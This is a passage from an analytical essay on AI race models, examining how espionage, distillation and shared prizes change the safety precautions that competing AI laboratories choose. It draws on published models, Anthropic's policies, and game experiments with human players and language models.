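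If the AI needs three ideas, the lone researcher succeeds with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, and the group with probability 0.65³, or about 28%, which makes the group about 276 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are published, both need only the third, and the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how a few leaked ideas could remove most of a large team's advantage.

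Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws evidence from an actual race, the one to build the atomic bomb. Fewer than 0.1% of employees in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, were Soviet spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet leaders that the information was not American disinformation.

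The stolen design weakened a second barrier, the Western allies' attempt to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The ore left to the Soviets was poorly suited to making a uranium bomb but good enough for producing plutonium. Soviet engineers also used the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the United States released days after Hiroshima, as a general guide, and intelligence filled some of its gaps.

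The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved them perhaps two to three years. On that estimate, leakage cut their lag from six or seven years to four, a reduction of about a third to two-fifths.

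Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved the Soviets any time, because they checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, though he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Assadi treats Holloway's figure as an informed guess but finds it believable, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, especially for a programme whose scientists were already skilled enough to use what they received.

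The case supports only the premise that leakage shortens a lead. The United States already had the bomb in 1945, so the later Soviet gains are not evidence of whether a closer race would have made the first bomb project less careful. How well the case applies to AI also depends on the source of the leader's advantage. Assadi expects espionage to matter less if progress comes mainly from making existing systems larger, because there are then fewer brilliant ideas to steal. Engineering details would still be worth stealing, but researchers' judgement about which problems to work on would be hard to steal.

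Assadi argues that besides narrowing the gap, espionage can increase enmity and give teams more knowledge of their rivals. For example, the discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. In the race model, the extra enmity lowers safety further. In the example where a quarter of the gap leaks, the leader's safety falls from 0.375 to 0.3 if the victim's anger and the thief's fear of retaliation raise enmity from 0.8 to 1.

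The effect of teams knowing more about each other's capabilities is less clear. For two teams with µ = 10 and full enmity, who start with private information, a leak that closes half of every capability gap raises the risk from 0.013 to 0.053. If the teams also learn each other's capabilities, the risk reaches 0.187. But with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the same leak raises the risk from 0.188 to 0.556, and making capabilities public then lowers it to 0.417. The model doesn't cover spying, which informs only one side. Assadi's conclusion that espionage is dangerous on balance therefore depends mainly on the smaller lead and the greater enmity. Assadi also acknowledges a model in which close races can be safer, but expects the rise in enmity to outweigh that.

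Anthropic says Chinese AI laboratories have stayed close to American ones by distilling American models and by getting access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead would be four months with both routes open, they would together close 67% to 83% of the gap. These figures are upper limits for λ, because smuggled chips narrow the gap without passing on any of the leading laboratory's own technology. They also depend on Anthropic's own estimate of how well its proposals would work.

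### What the authors have at stake

Anthropic has the clearest interest in the conclusion. It competes with the Chinese laboratories, and in its paper it asks the US government to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI, all of which would help its business. That is a reason to check its estimates, particularly of how much leakage contributes, but a close race could put pressure on safety even if Anthropic benefits from saying so.

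Bostrom co-wrote the original race model and cites it in his essay, so the essay and the model don't count as independent support. He also thanks DeepMind's three founders for their comments, and DeepMind, as a leading laboratory, had something to lose from openness. But his conclusions are tentative, and he supports openness about safety techniques and goals. Assadi wrote with a fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which funds work on threats to humanity's survival. This may have favoured a focus on catastrophe, but Assadi has no obvious commercial stake. Assadi also warns that secrecy can make AI systems harder to understand, and that strict background checks could drive talented people from careful projects to careless ones.

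### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

The argument that a narrower gap lowers safety fails if the leader would have used its lead for something other than safety. The race model rules this out by assuming that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader turns all of its spare capability into safety and finishes only just ahead. A real company may want a wide margin to attract customers and investors. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead in 2028 "is growing", which means that the leaders are not giving it up for safety.

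The leading team may also not know that it is ahead. A commenter on Assadi's post pointed out that, with strict secrecy and no spies, a cautious team would have to assume its rivals were at least as advanced and so invest as little in safety as it could. The private-information case avoids this problem because each team knows the range µ and can judge from its own capability whether it is probably ahead, but real laboratories have no such range to use.

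If the objection is right, the gap effect is smaller but doesn't reverse. Suppose the gap in the earlier race allows the leader a safety level of up to s = 0.5, and the leader chooses 0.1 out of habit. A leak of half the gap lowers the maximum to 0.25, which is still above 0.1, so the leader's safety doesn't change. It falls only when λ exceeds 0.8. If the leader instead always chooses a fifth of the maximum, the same leak lowers its safety from 0.1 to 0.05. That is the same proportional loss as for a leader that always chooses the maximum, but a much smaller absolute loss.

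The best evidence on which description fits real companies comes from Anthropic's conduct. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund analyse the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its commitment to pause when it could not keep risks acceptably low, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible developers.

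This is close to a written version of s = Δ/e, in which the leader's precautions depend on its lead. The safeguards that Anthropic no longer promises to adopt alone include RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing model weights. A small lead could therefore mean weaker security, which could allow more theft and shrink the lead further. The policy permits stronger safeguards when the company is ahead, but that does not prove the company would adopt them. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy.

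At least one front-runner has used part of its lead for safety. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's weights, which helps prevent leaks, and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei noted that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. This one case doesn't show that Anthropic would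 have delayed longer if its lead had been longer.

Even a leader that uses its entire lead for safety work may not have enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If safety work reduces risk only once it is complete, and it takes three years, then a leak that halves a nine-month lead does not affect safety, because the leader could not have finished anyway. If the work takes six months, as in Bostrom's example, the same leak removes the entire benefit, because the leader no longer has time to finish. If every month of work helps a little, as in Gan's simulation, leakage reduces safety in either case. In that simulation, with leakage at half its usual rate, extending the leader's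 pause from 12 months to 15.2 lowers the risk from 25% to 18%.

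## When a narrower gap does not lower safety

The gap effect depends on the race model's simplifying assumptions that only the capability teams had before the race can leak, that the team with the highest score always wins, and that the loser's AI harms nobody. If these assumptions change, a leak that narrows the gap can leave safety unchanged or even raise it, although one of the changes makes leakage more dangerous.

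### When progress leaks as well as prior capability

In the formulas so far, a leak passes on part of the capability that the leader brought to the race, but a team that gets ahead by skipping precautions keeps all of that gain. Real leaks usually pass on some of both. If a company finishes a model three months early by cutting safety testing, and a rival steals the weights, the rival also benefits from the time saved.

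Suppose, then, that leakage closes a share λ of the whole difference in score. Team 1's lead shrinks from (c₁ − s₁) − (c₂ − s₂) to

(1 − λ)[(c₁ − s₁) − (c₂ − s₂)].

If the highest score is certain to win, this changes nothing unless λ = 1, because a smaller lead still wins. In the earlier race with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and enmity of 0.8, the second team can overtake a leader at s = 0.5 by cutting its own safety below 0.1, with or without the leak. The leader therefore stays at 0.5. When half of the prior capability gap leaked but the gains from cutting safety did not, the leader had to drop to 0.25.

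The result changes when the better team sometimes loses. Let a team that is ahead by d win with probability

1/[1 + exp(−d/σ)],

where σ measures the noise in the race. This is the logistic curve. With σ = 0.15, a lead of 0.1 wins 66% of the time and a lead of 0.3 wins 88% of the time. As σ approaches 0, the higher score wins for certain.

Take two equally capable teams with the same safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by (1 − λ)ε/(4σ). Winning instead of losing is worth se, as before. The cost is ε/2, because the team wins half the time and its AI is now riskier by ε. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

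s = 2σ/[(1 − λ)e],

up to a maximum of 1. This formula is worked out here and does not come from a published paper.

With σ = 0.15 and e = 0.6, both teams choose s = 0.5 when nothing leaks, 0.67 when a quarter of any lead leaks, and total safety when half of it leaks. The risk of disaster therefore falls from 0.5 to 0. Safety rises because leakage reduces how much a team gains by cutting corners. Without leakage, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 66%. When half of the lead leaks, the same cut raises that chance only to 58% but makes the team's AI just as dangerous.

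The kind of technology that leaks can matter more than the amount. The table shows one race with a capability gap of 0.45, e = 0.6 and σ = 0.15, where both teams know the gap and the size of the leak.

| What leaks | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Half of the prior capability gap | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Half of the whole difference in score | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

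A single theft early in the race is closer to the second row, because any gains the teams later make by hurrying stay private. Continuing access, such as distilling each new model as it comes out, is closer to the third row.

The third row applies only if two further conditions hold. Teams must expect the leak when they choose their precautions, because an unforeseen leak can't discourage them from cutting corners. Technology must also leak from whichever team is ahead. If only the laggard can copy its rival, a laggard that overtakes by taking risks keeps its whole gain, so it is still just as tempted to take them.

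### How decisive the race is

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same logistic curve. They call its steepness the decisiveness of the race, m, which equals 1/σ. At m = 0, the teams are equally likely to win whatever they do. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5, 73% at m = 10, and 98% at m = 40. The original race model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

If a share λ of every lead leaks, a race with decisiveness m becomes one with decisiveness (1 − λ)m, so the results that Emery-Xu and colleagues prove about m also apply to leakage of progress. They show that when teams have no information or only private information, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is already zero. Leakage of progress can then only lower the risk or leave it at zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when m is very large than when it is near zero. In their simulations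 of that case, risk climbs steeply with m and then declines slightly once m passes about 20.

They illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments knew roughly what a bomb required and how long it would take. American spending on the bomb rose to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. The United States also went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the theory, but the war also grew more desperate in those years, and greater enmity could explain the change too.

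When only prior capability leaks, decisiveness also determines whether a narrower gap lowers safety. Suppose the noise is twice as large as in the last example (σ = 0.3, or m = 3.3) and leaks repeatedly halve a gap that starts at 1.8. The leader chooses total safety throughout.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 99% | 0.70 | 0.002 |
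| 0.9 | 89% | 0.74 | 0.028 |
| 0.45 | 71% | 0.82 | 0.051 |
| 0.225 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.040 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

All of the danger here comes from the laggard. When it is far behind, it takes the most risks but almost never wins. As the gap narrows, it wins more often, but it also becomes more careful because it has a fair chance of winning and would bear the consequences of its own AI. At first, the increase in wins outweighs the added caution, so the risk rises. Below a gap of about 0.44, the added caution matters more, and further leakage makes the race safer.

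With less noise the familiar result returns. At σ = 0.15, closing a gap of 0.45 completely raises the risk from 0.26 to 0.5. Two level teams choose total safety only if σ is at least e/2, whereas a laggard with no real hope of winning does so only if σ is at least e. Between these two values, a race between equals is perfectly safe and a race with a laggard is not. (These calculations, too, are an extension of the published model.)

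Nobody has measured m for AI. In a forum post about their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories have regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety research, which the original model does not predict for teams that know they are close. They suggest the reason is that progress is uncertain enough for small leads to be worth little. That is plausible, though laboratories could also be investing in safety because customers want reliable products. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect decisiveness to be higher when a technology is a new version of an existing one or when a race is near its end. If they are right, a given leak of prior capability is more likely to reduce safety late in the race than early.

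### Leaks that reveal who is ahead

Teams can also learn from a leak how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of this knowledge depends on the size of the gap. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader can be more careful. If they discover they are close, they cut their precautions sharply, since even a small cut may win the race.

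Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In simulations with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information was more dangerous than public information when m was below 6, and less dangerous when m was above 6. Under public information, the teams' scores end up very close, so a little randomness removes most of the benefit of a small cut in safety. Under private information, the more capable team is usually well ahead, and the same randomness hardly affects its choices. Safety therefore recovers faster under public information as a race becomes less decisive.

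Public information can also increase risk only very slightly. For the same µ and e, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which assume that m is infinite, give a risk of about 0.495 in both cases.

This qualifies the earlier comparison, in which a leak that also made capabilities public could be much worse than one that did not. That comparison used a race in which the higher score always won. In a race where it doesn't always win, the knowledge of capabilities that comes with a leak may offset some of the damage from the narrower gap. This is more likely when the gap is still wide after the leak, because the teams then learn that they aren't close.

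The offset also requires both sides to learn the truth, so it does not apply to secret theft. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and deliberate disclosure to future work. Disclosing progress can provoke a rival even when the purpose is safety. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability reveals how far its research has got and sometimes leads a competitor to speed up.

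*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can agree to hold back without a contract, because each expects the other to resume racing if it cheats. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. A leak that exposed secret progress sooner would reduce that temptation. The one-shot race lacks this benefit because teams choose their precautions once and can't punish each other.

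### A laggard that deploys what it took

In the original race model, only the winner's precautions affect safety. But a laggard that has copied a powerful AI system can deploy it and cause an accident while the leader is still working on the next one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting both teams contribute to overall safety. If the winner's share is γ, overall safety is

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

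with γ between 0.5 and 1. The original model has γ = 1. Consider the earlier race in which the leader chose 0.5 and the second team 0.1. If γ falls to 0.75 and neither team reacts, overall safety is 0.4 instead of 0.5. After a leak of half the gap, when the teams choose 0.25 and 0.05, it is 0.2 instead of 0.25.

The teams usually react by taking fewer precautions. Part of the benefit of a team's precautions now depends on a rival winning, and a team with high enmity cares little about what happens then. Each team also knows that its precautions can't prevent an accident by the other. When the teams have no information about capabilities, their safety is the original level multiplied by 1 − (1 − γ)e. This is a reduction of 20% at e = 0.8 and γ = 0.75, and of 45% at e = 0.9 and γ = 0.5.

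Weak teams have a reason to be more careful, because their precautions now count even if they lose. But in simulations with public information, with e = 0.9 and m set to 5 and 10, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that an opposing effect outweighed this one, and risk rose steadily as the loser's share grew.

A theft that lets the laggard deploy can therefore do damage in two ways, by narrowing the gap and by lowering γ. The lower γ does damage even if the leader was so far ahead that the leak removed only its surplus lead, a loss that would not have reduced safety by itself.

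Gan's month-by-month simulation has the same feature. The laggard's most advanced system can itself cause a catastrophe, and only the laggard's own safety knowledge protects against it. The leader's safety research does not leak along with its capability, except in a variant where an agreement commits the laggard to using that research. This is a sensible default for stolen weights, but it fits published research less well, because a paper can describe a safety method as easily as a training method.

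### When a frustrated laggard is the main danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if the rivals are hostile enough and the laggard is good enough to have a chance of winning. This is the conclusion most at odds with the gap effect.

The model has two states and three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state may move up a level by chance. It then either waits or deploys any version up to its own level. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is risky, but a version one level below that is much safer because the state understands it better. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and sure to work. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win. The winner's payoff is 0, the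 loser's is −e, and a disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1.

When the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1, the laggard can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge. If the laggard reaches level 2 and ties the leader, it can deploy the same level of capability as before with more understanding and less danger.

One example sets the risk of disaster at 11% for a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge and 1% for a deployment one level below. If a laggard that has reached only level 1 deploys there, and a level-1 deployment ends the race 14% of the time, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. When the laggard is otherwise sure to lose and e = 0.9, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. The chance of victory then adds 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 to its expected utility and the risk of disaster subtracts 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011, so it deploys. At e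 = 0.7 the figures are 0.021 and 0.033, so it waits. If it had caught up to level 2, a level-1 deployment would give it a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

That is a simplified version of the laggard's decision. The full result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a level-1 deployment ends the race, a product that measures how strongly the laggard wants to gamble. Under certain conditions on the other parameters, Stafford and colleagues prove that there are three cases:

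- If the product is at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment (0.02 in the example), neither state deploys until the technology is safe, and there is no danger in a gap or a tie.
- If the product is above that but below a second threshold, the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys cautiously once it catches up. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap.
- If the product is above the second threshold, the laggard gambles while it is behind. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie.

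The effect of a leak depends on where the laggard starts. A laggard with hopeless technology gives up, however hostile it is. A leak that makes its technology usable but still inferior leads it to gamble, and a further leak that brings it level with the leader makes it more careful. The danger is greatest at intermediate gaps, as in the table of halved gaps, although the two models share little beyond a chance that the laggard wins. If enmity is moderate, the laggard doesn't gamble even when it is behind, so catching up can only add risk.

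Stafford and colleagues apply this to a world in which cyber espionage leaves great powers with no secrets. Hostile rivals would take fewer risks at the same level than if one were behind. But states that had been too far behind to compete would become able to, and with more states in contention, each would have less hope of winning by waiting for a safe version. A state that expected to lose its lead to spies would also have a reason to use it before its rivals caught up.

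The model uses one level of knowledge for both what a state can build and how well it understands what it builds, which limits how far the result applies to stolen AI. Catching up is reassuring in the model because it brings understanding. A laggard that steals a file of weights may get the capability of level 2 with the understanding of level 1. The model doesn't include this combination, which would presumably be worse than having both at level 1 or both at level 2. The hopeful result fits leaks through staff moves, documents and published research better, since these carry know-how.

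Even a leak of safety knowledge can raise the overall risk. With enmity at e = 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that if deploying at the limit carries a disaster risk below about 17%, both states do so at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and above 20% the leader waits as well. If a safety technique reached both states and cut the risk from 21% to 16%, they would deploy when they would otherwise have waited, and the overall risk would rise. At higher enmity, the states are more willing to deploy even without the technique, so better techniques are more likely to help.

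The authors also choose the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several, so their comparison describes rivals that manage to coordinate on restraint. With only three levels, the model can compare a tie with a gap but can't show how small a gap must be to have the same effect as a tie.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives another reason why level rivals might be safer. Its two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of that research. In the paper's "pacing equilibrium", a firm that is behind always races. The leader races up to a point, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause, provided they haven't gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. A leak that brings the firm that is behind level with the leader could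 therefore stop it racing.

The same leak could also end the leader's restraint. If it creates a tie when both firms are already far beyond safe levels, they keep racing. If the risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium, whatever the gap. The paper doesn't include leakage, so these are inferences from its rules for firms that are tied and for firms with a gap between them.

### An experiment with human players

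The models make different predictions about how laggards behave, which an experiment can test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had them play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediate points than Safe: 2.4 versus 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 versus 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

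The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had played Unsafe in half of its rounds faced a 30% chance.

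Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, so their findings about race position are exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players at the average race position who had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe as if the rival had also played Safe. Position mattered too, but less reliably. After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have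 about a 57% chance when one step behind.

This evidence for the paper's title is thin. Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant. The effect also depends on what the player has just done. After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe rival, the estimates add up to +0.17, so being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. When the researchers fitted a single effect of position for all situations, it was not significant at the 5% level.

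The effect of position is hard to estimate partly because players' own moves helped determine their positions. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer Unsafe tend to be ahead, which can hide a tendency for players to take risks when they are behind. This would explain why the estimated effect grew when the researchers controlled for the first move, which partly reflects a player's preference for Unsafe. The true effect of falling behind could therefore be larger than the estimate, but only an experiment that assigned positions at random could establish that.

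If falling behind does make people take more risks, helping a laggard catch up should make it safer, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. But lifting the laggard by one step also cuts the leader's advantage by one step. Under the same estimate, the statistical model therefore predicts that the leader's odds of playing Unsafe rise by the same factor by which the laggard's fall. Some of the risk-taking would shift from the laggard to the leader, and the total could stay about the same.

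The experiment also limited the harm from a setback to the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race model harms everyone. A leader in the experiment therefore had no reason to fear a reckless laggard's accident or to hurry to prevent it.

### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and the human average was 56%.

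Pham and colleagues refitted the human data and got almost the same position effect as the original paper (−0.295). This confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence about people. The language models differed in how they responded to falling behind. For several of them, the position effect was weak, had the opposite sign, or could not be estimated because the model nearly always made the same choice.

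Results were similarly mixed in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it led or shared the lead and in 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 63% of the time as a leader and 50% in last place. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless a prompt told it otherwise. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from selection, since a model that plays Unsafe more often is more likely to lead.

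Language models may also not follow the game well. When the researchers tested another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A model that can't work out whether it is behind can't adjust its play sensibly. The seven models in the main comparison may track the race better, but this test didn't include them.

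Neither experiment varied leakage. In the experiment with human players, treatments differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, and no steps passed from one player to the other. Pham and colleagues varied the model, the risk, the wording of the prompt and the number of players. A direct test would move randomly chosen trailing players forward by part of the gap, tell some pairs about this in advance, and record both players' choices. Advance notice would separate the two kinds of leak described at the start of this section, because players have less reason to take risks for a lead only if they expect to lose part of it.

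## How a less valuable win weakens the incentive to race

Prize leakage (ρ) reduces the winner's advantage without changing the capability gap. If the losing team can copy the finished AI a month after the race, it loses less by coming second, so a team that expects this has less reason to hurry or cut corners. In the race model, this prize effect can change only safety, because each team's capability is fixed. In models where firms choose their pace, it also slows development.

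### Safety when a win pays W and a loss pays L

Armstrong and colleagues give the winner of a safe race a payoff of 1 and each loser 1 − e. To allow for leakage, we can replace these payoffs with W for the winner and L for each loser, and keep the payoff from a disaster at 0.

Under public information, the second team again compares overtaking with staying behind. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, overtaking requires a safety level just under s − Δ and pays almost (s − Δ)W. Staying behind pays sL. The leader can add precautions until the two are equal:

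(s − Δ)W = sL, which gives s = Δ/(1 − L/W),

up to a maximum of 1. With W = 1 and L = 1 − e, this is the familiar Δ/e. The term 1 − L/W takes the place of enmity, and it is the fraction of a winner's payoff that a team gives up by losing. It replaces e in the no-information and private-information formulas too, because in every case a small cut in safety may gain s(W − L) and puts a payoff of W at greater risk.

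With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 without leakage. Prize leakage of ρ = 0.5 reduces the winner's advantage, W − L, from 0.6 to 0.3. The effect on safety depends on who gains or loses from the leakage.

If the leak helps the loser at no cost to the winner, the loser's payoff L rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Enmity falls from e to (1 − ρ)e, or 0.3, and the leader chooses total safety. If the change is split equally between the two, the winner's payoff W drops to 0.85, L rises to 0.55, and safety rises only to 0.85. If the whole change comes out of the winner's payoff, W is 0.7, L stays at 0.4, and safety is 0.7.

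A leak improves safety less when the winner bears more of the loss, because a disaster destroys the winner's payoff, W, and a winner with a smaller W has less to lose. At full enmity, a leak that only hurts the winner does not improve safety. The loser gets 0 with or without the leak, so the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's, L/W, stays at 0 however small W becomes.

The last column of the table averages the risk over all races between two teams with µ = 1.

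| Effect of the leak | W | L | 1 − L/W | Leader's safety at Δ = 0.3 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Loser gains 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Loser gains 0.15, winner loses 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Winner loses 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Both lose 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

In the last row, both teams suffer equally, perhaps because criminals use stolen copies to attack everyone. The winner's advantage is still 0.6, so ρ is 0, but safety falls because both teams have less to protect.

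How copying affects the winner and the loser depends on the prize. If a country copies its rival's AI to find new medicines, the rival loses little. If it copies a military system, the rival loses about as much security as the country gains. When cheap copies push down the price of a commercial model, much of the benefit goes to customers, and the laboratory that lost the race may gain nothing.

Bova and colleagues derive a similar result for a Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Their formula allows for benefits that go to third parties. If the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, enmity is multiplied by

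(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d measures how little the firms value the causes that receive the money. At d = 0 they value the donation as much as their own profit, and at d = 1 it is as bad to them as a disaster. With half the prize pledged, enmity halves at d = 0, falls by a third at d = 0.5 and does not change at d = 1. In the example, the leader's safety would be 1, 0.75 and 0.5. A leak that enriches outsiders should work the same way, so it makes the race safer only to the extent that the teams care about those outsiders.

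As with leaks of progress, this works only if the teams expect the leak.

### How the prize affects speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, models three laboratories that choose how fast to develop AI. They pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers.

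A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three laboratories. Otherwise, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. In the main example, Π is three times B. The parameter κ determines how strongly a head start raises a laboratory's odds of winning. It is 0.075 per month and plays much the same role as decisiveness in the race model.

Slower development is safer in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which converts to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.39. V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. A laboratory accepts the delay if V is large enough to make up for what it loses by waiting.

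Suppose all three laboratories are level, B is 1 and Π is 3. Each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected stake is 2. A month's delay reduces that stake by 0.25% because money is worth less later. The delay also lowers the laboratory's chance of winning by about κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points, which reduces the stake by another 0.05, or 2.5%. In total, the delay reduces the stake by about 2.75%.

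The laboratory controls only one of the three development efforts, so its own delay removes only a third of V. It waits if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. Written with N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of everything at stake, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π = Π/(Π + NB), which is 0.5 in the example. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, and Gan rounds the total to 8.3% a month. At the racing pace, a delay that saved this much would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

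A rule that slowed all three laboratories together would need a saving of only r, or 0.25% a month. Nobody's odds of winning would change, and each month of delay would remove all of V. A racing laboratory needs a saving 33 times as large.

Now suppose that leakage makes half the prize common, so that all three laboratories share it equally whoever wins. The prize that depends on winning falls to 1.5, and each laboratory's secure business rises to 1.5. The total at stake is still 6, so π falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the condition becomes

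V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π/2,

with the original π. Halving κ gives exactly the same condition. It makes no difference to the required saving whether a head start wins the prize half as reliably or wins half as much. The link to leakage is an addition to Gan's model, but Gan calculates both versions. With κ halved, takeoff lasts 29.4 months and the risk is 49%, compared with 18 months and 75% in the original race. With π at 0.25, the risk is 48.7%.

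| Case | Required saving per month | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the whole prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the prize common, or κ halved | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Whole prize common | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or instant publication by all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

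The research shares look tiny because computing power in the model doubles every six months, which speeds up even a laboratory that spends little on research. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months.

If half the prize disappears instead of being shared by the laboratories, the prize falls to 1.5 and each business is still worth 1. Then π is one-third and the required saving is 5.75%, compared with 4.5% when the laboratories share that half. As in the race model, sharing value weakens the incentive to race more than destroying it does.

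### Instant publication

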